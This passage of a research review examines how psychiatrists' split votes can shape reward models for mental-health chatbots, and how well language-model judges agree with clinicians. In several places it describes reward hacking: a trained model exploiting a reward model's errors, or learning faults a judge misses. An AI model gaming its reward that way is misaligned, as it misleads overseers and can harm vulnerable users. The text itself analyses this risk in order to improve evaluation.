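|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 46 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 93 | 98 | 86 | 42 | 48 |
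| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77 | 85 | 95 | 83 | 54 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 | 76 | 82 | 65 | 68 | 56 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 69 | 73 | 80 | 58 | 76 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 78 | 83 | 60 | 50 | 37 |
| MMedS-Llama-3 8B (medical) | 58 | 74 | 69 | 57 | 42 | 33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39 | 50 | 45 | 33 | 35 | 26 |
| MentaLLaMA 7B (mental health) | 39 | 54 | 36 | 33 | 35 | 30 |

Fine-tuning on other medical data brought no reliable gain. MMedS-Llama-3, trained on a large collection of clinical tasks, scored 7 points lower overall than Llama 3.1 8B. MedGemma did better than Gemma on triage, but there were only about 25 triage questions, so each score is uncertain by nearly 20 points in either direction. The team found no open model fine-tuned for psychiatric decisions, so the results can't show whether training on questions like MENTAT's would help.

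Lamparth and colleagues conclude that models struggle with ambiguous tasks. The scoring exaggerates this difficulty because it accepts only one option per question. A model that picks an answer favoured by a third of the psychiatrists gets no credit, and neither would a psychiatrist in that third. The team could have scored models by the probability they gave each option, but those probabilities aren't available for most of the closed models. The published scores therefore reflect little of the disagreement preserved in the dataset.

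### What a label of 0.67 changes in training

Suppose two of three psychiatrists prefer answer A to answer B. Let $q$ be the label and $\Delta$ the reward model's gap, the reward of A minus the reward of B. The preference loss for this pair is

$$L(\Delta) = -\,q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

A majority vote sets $q$ to 1 and removes the last term. Keeping the split sets $q$ to 2/3, or about 0.67.

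| Reward gap | Loss with a majority label of 1 | Loss with a label of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.67 |

To find the lowest point, set the slope of the loss, $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, to 0. This gives

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is log 2 = 0.69 when $q$ is 2/3. At that gap, the reward model gives A a 67% chance of being preferred. With a majority label there is no lowest point, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Training then goes on pushing the two answers apart until something else stops it.

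The label of 0.67 gives the same average loss as entering the pair three times, twice with A as the winner and once with B. Using one randomly chosen psychiatrist's label for each pair also preserves the split on average, but taking the majority vote discards it.

The fraction is still a rough estimate when only three people vote. A panel of three would split two to one in A's favour 24% of the time if 90% of psychiatrists preferred A, and 38% of the time if opinion were evenly divided.

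An accurate label preserves the disagreement in the reward, but the model's answers may not reflect it. In DPO, the reward gap is $\beta$ times the difference in how far training has raised the two log-probabilities. A two-to-one vote for A over B corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that gap requires a difference of 6.9, which makes A about 1,000 times more likely relative to B than before training. The trained model will then practically always answer A, unless B was far more likely at the start.

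*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) questions whether a model should match the split in votes, since fitting it closely can leave a poor answer as the most likely one. The paper's method multiplies the gap inside the DPO loss by $2q-1$, where $q$ is the majority's share of the vote. The factor is 1 for a unanimous pair, 1/3 for a vote of two to one and 0 for a tie, so contested pairs have less influence but still favour the majority. The method did better than matching the split, though a language model supplied the vote shares.

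Both methods reduce the influence of contested pairs, which is a drawback in mental health because the training signal would be weakest for the people most at risk. Jafari and colleagues found more disagreement about high-severity cases (an average deviation of 0.552) than about moderate ones (0.497), and the most about severe depression (0.649).

### Results from general preference data

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on vote shares and on majority labels from the same general-purpose datasets. Neither kind of label consistently gave higher accuracy. On RewardBench, majority labels did better after training on MultiPref (75.9% against 71.7%), and vote shares did better after training on HelpSteer3 (79.4% against 77.7%).

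The difference was clearer when the team used the MultiPref reward models for reinforcement learning. Majority labels had looked more accurate on this dataset, but the reward model trained on them soon led to worse answers, according to a separate reward model used as the judge. The language model had learned to exploit errors in the majority-label model. Fang and colleagues don't report this rapid decline for an ordinary reward model trained on vote shares. They do report it for a vote-share model that was also meant to estimate, from comparisons alone, how far raters differ, so vote shares don't prevent the problem by themselves. Vote shares may have helped the ordinary model by producing smaller reward gaps, which left the language model less to gain from answers that scored highly by mistake.

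Fang and colleagues also developed a way to report a range instead of a mean. Their reward model gives each answer an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$, which is large when raters differ. Comparisons between answers can't determine the spread by themselves, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The team therefore added two labels per answer, one for whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high standard. Language models or an existing reward model supplied these labels. MENTAT's slider ratings already contain such information from psychiatrists, who rated each option on its own.

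A developer can then choose answers by a cautious estimate such as $r - 1.28s$. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 90% of them would be above this value. An answer with an average $r$ of 4 and a spread $s$ of 1 gets 2.72, while one with an average of 3.5 and a spread of 0.3 gets 3.12, so the developer would choose the second, less divisive answer. In the team's tests, choosing by cautious estimates gave better answers than choosing by averages.

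### Separate reward models for raters or groups

If the dataset records who gave each rating, a developer can train a separate reward model for each psychiatrist. The three psychiatrists with different outlooks on chatbots' replies disagree over disclaimers, and their reward models would preserve that disagreement. But each model would learn from only one person's ratings.

A single reward model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual person. As a compromise, *PEBS* (2026) estimates how each rater uses the scale and pulls those estimates towards the group's average. This corrects for differences in how strictly raters score, but it can't represent a dispute over which of two replies is better, because stretching or shifting a scale leaves the order of the replies unchanged.

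Developers can also group similar raters to get more data for each model. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorted 21 raters into two groups. The two group models picked the preferred answer in 53.2% and 52.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.1% for a single model of all 21 raters. All three did little better than chance, so the experiment provides little evidence for grouping.

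Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Without grouping raters or identifying them, their method trains a small set of reward models to reproduce the split in raters' preferences. If two thirds of the raters preferred response A to response B, reward models with two thirds of the total weight should score A higher. In their tests, this matched the raters' splits better than any single reward model could.

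The reward models in such a set don't have to correspond to real schools of thought. Suppose half of a panel wants every reply to include a disclaimer, and half wants every reply to mention a crisis line. We can't tell from the vote shares whether the two halves are the same psychiatrists. One set of reward models might combine the two demands and another might separate them, and both would fit the data.

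Two other proposals assume that some votes deserve less trust. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) treats a clinician's decision to override an AI system's recommendation as a preference, and gives more weight to clinicians estimated to be more capable. The estimate starts from credentials, experience and specialty, and changes as data accumulate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely it is that a label is reversed or that the answers are really tied, based on how strongly the model in training already favours one answer. Both could help with careless mistakes, but PLC-DPO may treat a psychiatrist's principled dissent as an error because the model has learned the majority's view.

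### Training on clinicians' disagreement

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fine-tuned a language model on clinicians' split votes and compared it with one trained on their majority votes. The closest clinical result is for images. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025) trained a model to mark cancer patterns in tissue, using the share of pathologists who chose each label for each point of the image. It reports that this model performed better than one trained on majority votes. Some of its measures probably favour this method, because they are higher when a model matches the spread of opinion.

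*Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision* describes a plan to do the same with videos of patients who have trouble performing learned movements. If two of three raters judge a movement impaired, the training target will be about two thirds. The study has no results yet.

Work on classifying text suggests a cheaper option, in which a clinical team might need several psychiatrists for only a small calibration set. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) trained a model on majority labels for the severity of cyberbullying, then adjusted its probabilities, which recovered most of the split between raters. The adjustment works best with individual votes. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), a model's error against people's actual splits was 0.318 after adjustment to majority votes and 0.265 after adjustment to the splits themselves. But these models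 choose from a fixed list of labels, and nobody can list every reply a chatbot might write.

### One reply to one person

A model that has learned how psychiatrists disagree still has to give the user a single reply. Suppose eight psychiatrists use MENTAT's sliders to rate two replies to a suicidal message. Five rate reply A at 95 and three rate it at 10, while all eight rate reply B at 70.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Chosen |
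|---|---|---|---|
| More psychiatrists rate it higher | 5 | 3 | A |
| Higher average | 63 | 70 | B |
| Higher lowest rating | 10 | 70 | B |

The ratings are complete and no information has been lost, but the choice still depends on the rule.

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use a set of models that reflect different views. The system can show several answers or merge them into one, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Showing two answers could work well for documentation, where a psychiatrist can compare two summaries of an interview and keep the better one. It is much less suitable for someone in crisis, who would have to judge between two professional opinions about their own safety. If users choose the model, a person who doesn't want to be sent to hospital could pick the one least likely to suggest it. With random selection,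 two people could send the same message and only one would be told to seek emergency care.

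## Using a language model in place of the clinician as rater

Having several psychiatrists rate every answer is slow, and even one rating per answer soon becomes impractical. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had mental health professionals rate answers to counselling questions, and the median rater spent 82 minutes on 20 answers, or about four minutes on each. A short reinforcement-learning run like ClinAlign's, with 20 steps of 64 questions, produces 10,240 answers if the model writes eight to each question. Rating them at that speed would take one professional about 700 hours, and every new training run would produce new answers to rate.

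Many developers use a language model as the rater, as the PsyCoPref team did for its labels and OpenAI does with GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's grader. Clinicians then only write the criteria or check a sample. How well this works varies a great deal between attributes and depends on how the criteria are worded.

### Faults that experts saw and judges missed

Li and colleagues took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous questions. For each question, they collected answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the therapist answer that had the most upvotes. The 100 raters were mostly counsellors, social workers and family therapists, with ten psychologists and one psychiatrist. Five raters evaluated each answer without knowing its source, giving 2,000 evaluations. They scored overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency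 and toxicity, and marked whether the answer contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

The raters' alpha was between 0.72 and 0.83 on the five scored attributes, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. One likely reason is that these answers were easier to tell apart, with average overall scores ranging from 2.60 for the forum's therapists to 4.29 for Llama 3.3.

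Nine language models then rated the same answers on the same criteria, and most gave higher scores than the experts did. GPT-4.1's scores, which the LLUMI team used as a comparison for its own model, are typical:

| Answers by | Overall: experts, GPT-4.1 | Empathy: experts, GPT-4.1 | Specificity: experts, GPT-4.1 | Medical advice: experts, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28, 4.57 | 3.37, 4.82 | 3.46, 4.25 | 7%, 1% |
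| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26, 4.89 | 2.76, 4.80 | 3.50, 4.88 | 8%, 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.29, 5.00 | 4.22, 4.99 | 4.63, 5.00 | 14%, 1% |

GPT-4.1 added the most to the scores of the weakest answers, so a developer can't correct its ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. The experts rated Llama 1.46 points above Gemini on empathy, while GPT-4.1 rated it only 0.19 above. The experts found medical advice twice as often in Llama's answers as in GPT-4's, while GPT-4.1 found it equally rarely in both.

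Li and colleagues also point out that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the experts ranked it below. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the experts' average scores for the two models differed by only 0.02.

The toxicity results are more worrying. All nine judges gave the lowest toxicity scores even to answers that experts had flagged as harmful. When asked to quote the faulty passages, most judges found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two experts had marked. They did a little better on medical advice.

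Some of the gap on medical advice may come from how the term was defined. The experts flagged suggestions to try mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which many people would consider ordinary advice. The raters who spent the most time on the task also marked more sentences than the others. Li and colleagues did not calculate alpha for this attribute, so it is unclear how closely the experts agreed on what counts as medical advice.

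In a second experiment, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions to provoke six failures, such as naming a medication, speculating about symptoms or sounding apathetic. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals marked whether each of the 1,080 responses contained the failure its question was meant to provoke. Eight language models then marked the same responses, using a definition and an example of each failure. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.50.

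These scores are barely better than guessing. Based on an average of the published rates, about 26% of the responses contained the failure. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore have an F1 score of about 0.42, and one that always answered "no" would be right about 74% of the time, as often as the most accurate judge.

The professionals' labels may be partly to blame. The published rates are nearly all multiples of 1/20, and there were 20 questions for each failure, so it seems only one professional judged each response. A second professional might also have disagreed with many of those labels.

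### Ranking models and rating single answers

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared model judges with experts on a larger scale. Their first dataset, MentalBench-100k, contains 10,000 counselling exchanges, each with one human reply and nine replies by language models. For the second, MentalAlign-70k, three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges rated all ten replies in 1,000 of these exchanges from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, so the experts and each judge produced 70,000 ratings.

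The experts spent roughly 80 to 170 hours in total. That is just enough time for one expert to read each exchange once, at four to nine seconds per score, so most replies probably have only one expert's ratings. Badawi and colleagues give no figure in their main results for how closely the three experts agreed.

The table gives each judge's ICC with the experts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Differences in strictness don't affect this version of the ICC. The last column shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the experts'.

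| Attribute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Judges minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.88 (0.76–0.98) | 0.85 (0.65–0.98) | 0.86 (0.56–0.96) | 0.95 (0.74–0.98) | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.92 (0.83–0.97) | 0.86 (0.66–0.96) | 0.88 (0.52–0.96) | 0.92 (0.64–0.98) | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.91 (0.43–0.96) | 0.84 (0.33–0.89) | 0.84 (0.40–0.92) | 0.88 (0.48–0.95) | +0.58 to +0.82 |
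| Helpfulness | 0.90 (0.73–0.99) | 0.80 (0.41–0.92) | 0.73 (0.27–0.83) | 0.87 (0.58–0.93) | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.79 (0.56–0.96) | 0.82 (0.55–0.88) | 0.36 (0.14–0.78) | 0.87 (0.64–0.94) | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.73 (0.39–0.99) | 0.53 (0.27–0.83) | 0.31 (0.01–0.77) | 0.34 (0.07–0.67) | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.69 (0.33–0.96) | 0.48 (0.12–0.86) | 0.38 (0.08–0.87) | 0.26 (0.08–0.70) | +0.12 to +0.25 |

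Badawi and colleagues conclude that language model judges are reliable on guidance and informativeness, less clearly reliable on empathy, and unreliable on safety and relevance. On empathy, the judges ranked the models much as the experts did, but the intervals are wide and the judges inflated their scores more than on any other attribute.

These ICCs compare the judges' average scores for each source of replies over the 1,000 exchanges, which gives nine averages per judge and attribute. An ICC of 0.95 for o4-mini on guidance therefore means that it ranked the nine sources in nearly the same order as the experts, with similar gaps between them. That is useful for choosing between models, but training needs a label for every answer.

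The paper's mean squared errors must come from single replies, because they are far too large for averages that agree this closely. They therefore give an idea of how well the judges scored individual replies. For o4-mini on guidance, the mean squared error is 1.114 and the average overrating is 0.44. After correcting for the overrating, the typical difference from the expert's score is √(1.114 − 0.44²) = 0.96, almost a full point on a five-point scale. So even on an attribute where the judges look most reliable, a judge and an expert would often prefer different replies when two were close in quality. It is unknown how much of that difference comes from the expert's own inconsistency.

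As with the psychiatrists' harm scores, a narrow range of scores partly explains the low ICCs for safety. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance.

The judges' leniency on safety is more serious than Badawi and colleagues suggest. They describe the bias as low, since no judge overrated safety by more than 0.25 points. But in the comparison with o4-mini, the experts averaged 4.72 out of 5, a deduction of only 0.28 points. o4-mini averaged 4.97, a deduction of 0.03, which is almost 90% smaller. Subtracting 0.25 from all its scores would correct the average but would not identify the replies the experts had marked down.

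### Suicide risk and psychosis

Language-model judges have done better when they worked from a list of specific behaviours. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes a test of the judge in VERA-MH, a safety test for mental health chatbots. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They used a 30-item form to rate the chatbot's behaviour on five dimensions: whether it noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. The rating for each dimension was best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant.

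Agreement among the clinicians (alpha) was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). GPT-4o, using the same form, reached 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) against the clinicians' majority verdict, and the four judges tested ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority verdict is less erratic than one clinician's, so this comparison slightly favors the judges. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was almost unchanged at 0.76. In this test, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

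GPT-4o was not generally lenient either. In 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians' ratings, it underestimated serious harm 61 times and overestimated it 53 times. But the judges still missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 cases in which a majority of clinicians found a high potential for harm.

Some of these misses follow a pattern. Clinicians gave the worst rating for AI boundaries 13.7% of the time, mostly because the chatbot had diagnosed the user, while GPT-4o gave it only 3.3% of the time. The model judges in CounselBench overlooked a similar fault when they passed answers containing medical advice.

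The test also provides little evidence of how well a judge recognises a hurtful tone. Of the clinicians' 322 ratings of high potential for harm, 279 concerned whether the chatbot had asked clearly about suicidal thoughts or guided the user to human help, and only two concerned whether it was supportive. All the authors and raters work for Spring Health, a mental health company, and the raters trained together, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

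Each judge almost always repeated its own verdicts, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs, but agreement among the four judges was only 0.78. A judge's consistency therefore isn't evidence that it is right, and replacing one judge with another can change the labels. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in depression scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%.

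*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) presents seven yes-or-no questions for judging replies to people with delusions or hallucinations, such as whether a reply validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists helped to develop the questions. Two raters then answered them for 64 replies, giving 448 verdicts each, and reached a kappa of 0.80. They settled their differences by discussion. The paper describes them only as human raters in its account of the method, so they may not have been clinicians.

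Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the settled verdicts had a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

High agreement on a list of questions doesn't show that the list describes good care. Reese and colleagues fault any reply that challenges the delusion or gives practical advice. OpenAI's example of a good reply to the user who believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts would have both faults, because it contradicts him and suggests ways to calm down.

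### An evaluator trained on clinicians' choices

A language model can also learn from clinicians before it replaces them as rater. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a simulated psychiatric clinic in which a language model interviews a patient, orders examinations, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. To grade the model's work, they trained five evaluators, together called MentalEval, from the small open model Qwen3 8B. Each scores one attribute from 1 to 5: empathy, professionalism in the interview, quality of the clinical notes, diagnostic rigor or appropriateness of the treatment.

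Language models wrote all the training evaluations, and clinicians only chose among them. Five large models scored each piece of work and explained their scores. If enough models gave the same score, their explanations became examples for SFT. If not, a clinician picked the evaluation that best matched the quality of the work. Evaluations with the same score as the clinician's choice became the preferred answers for DPO, and the others became the rejected answers.

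This saves clinicians' time for cases where the models disagree. However, the models can agree and still all be wrong. Every judge in CounselBench gave the lowest toxicity scores to answers that experts had flagged, and under MentalEval's procedure a shared mistake like that would go into training without a clinician seeing it.

The finished evaluators reached an average weighted kappa of 0.944 with specialists, compared with 0.677 for a general judge that received the same kind of rubric. (The 22 clinicians mentioned in the paper's abstract rated the realism of the simulated clinic, not the evaluators.)

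A kappa of 0.944 is possible only if the specialists' labels were very reliable. The correlation between a judge's scores and a set of labels can't normally exceed the square root of the labels' reliability, so 0.944 requires a reliability of at least 0.944² = 0.89. The three psychiatrists' average ratings in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a reliability of 0.52, which would limit a perfect judge to about 0.72. Labels can be much more reliable if the test contains only items that all the specialists scored the same, but that removes the hard cases, where a clinic would most want to know how the judge performs.

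The crowdworkers reached a weighted kappa of 0.904 with the specialists, which also suggests that the items were easy and that telling good work from bad on this test required little psychiatric training.

The scores from the finished benchmark are another reason for caution. Human experts scored 83.2% on identifying the patient's disorder, while QwQ 32B, an open model, scored 26.4%. But QwQ received 3.14 out of 5 for diagnostic rigor and the experts 2.54. The experts also had the lowest empathy score in the benchmark. Rigor covers the written reasoning as well as the conclusion, and busy clinicians may write shorter explanations. Even so, if Yang and colleagues' evaluators supplied the reward in training, a model could gain more from writing a thorough argument than from reaching the right diagnosis.

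### Why some judges agree with clinicians

Specific behaviours are easier to judge than broad qualities. A rater can check the text to see whether a chatbot gave the number of a crisis line, but to decide whether it was warm enough, the rater has to imagine how a particular person would feel on reading it. The judges for suicide risk and psychosis were mostly asked about specific behaviours, while those in CounselBench and MentalAlign-70k had to score qualities such as empathy. Reese and colleagues suggest that judges in an earlier study agreed very little with human raters because its criteria were too broad and its ten-point scale too fine.

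The 120 questions written to provoke failures show that asking a yes-or-no question is not enough. "Is this reply apathetic?" is still a question about a broad quality, and some other failures, such as speculating about symptoms, are specific but have no clear boundary.

The more successful projects also did more to get consistent labels from people. The VERA-MH raters trained together, and the researchers used their majority verdict. Reese and colleagues rewrote questions that had produced poor agreement, then had the raters discuss their remaining differences. These steps make the criteria clearer for a model judge as well as for people. They also make the judge's score look better, because the judge no longer has to match one person's hasty or unusual verdict.

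We can't tell how much each of these differences matters, because the studies used different replies, raters and statistics. Separating their effects would require the same clinicians and judges to rate one set of replies twice, once with broad scores and once with a list of behaviours.

### How a judge's leniency reaches the trained model

If a judge adds half a point to every answer's score, the effect is the same as with a lenient psychiatrist. Preference pairs and GRPO advantages don't change, but more answers pass a fixed cut-off for SFT.

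Leniency towards a particular fault is much more damaging. Suppose a distressed user receives two replies. Reply A is very warm but recommends a specific antidepressant, and reply B is slightly less warm and suggests seeing a doctor. The judge overlooks the problem with A and otherwise agrees with the clinicians:

| Rater | A: safety, empathy | B: safety, empathy | Average of A | Average of B | Preferred |
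|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2, 5 | 5, 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | B |
| Judge | 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | A |

Giving safety a weight of 0.9 would not help, because the judge gave both replies the same safety score, so the empathy scores would still determine which one is preferred. Both replies would also pass a rule requiring a safety score of at least 4. Training on this pair with DPO would then make the model more likely to recommend antidepressants, if that advice often comes with a warm tone. In GRPO, if every answer got a 5 for safety, the model would learn only from the other attributes.

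Whether a judge's misses are random or systematic matters more than how many there are. If it missed a random fifth of dangerous replies, the average penalty for danger would shrink by a fifth, and developers could compensate by raising the penalty. But if it always missed one kind of fault, such as diagnosing the user, that fault would never incur a penalty.

Training a model on a judge's ratings can also make the judge look better than it is. As a judge in the VERA-MH test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 of the 106 potentially very harmful cases. If training removed every fault of the kinds the judge caught and left the others alone, the judge would find no harmful cases, while clinicians would still find 24. The trained model might also learn to produce more of the faults the judge misses, if they raised its scores on other attributes.

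Checking a random sample of answers before training can't detect this, because the faults become common only after training. Developers who use a model judge can also have clinicians rate the trained model's answers, starting with those the judge scored highest.
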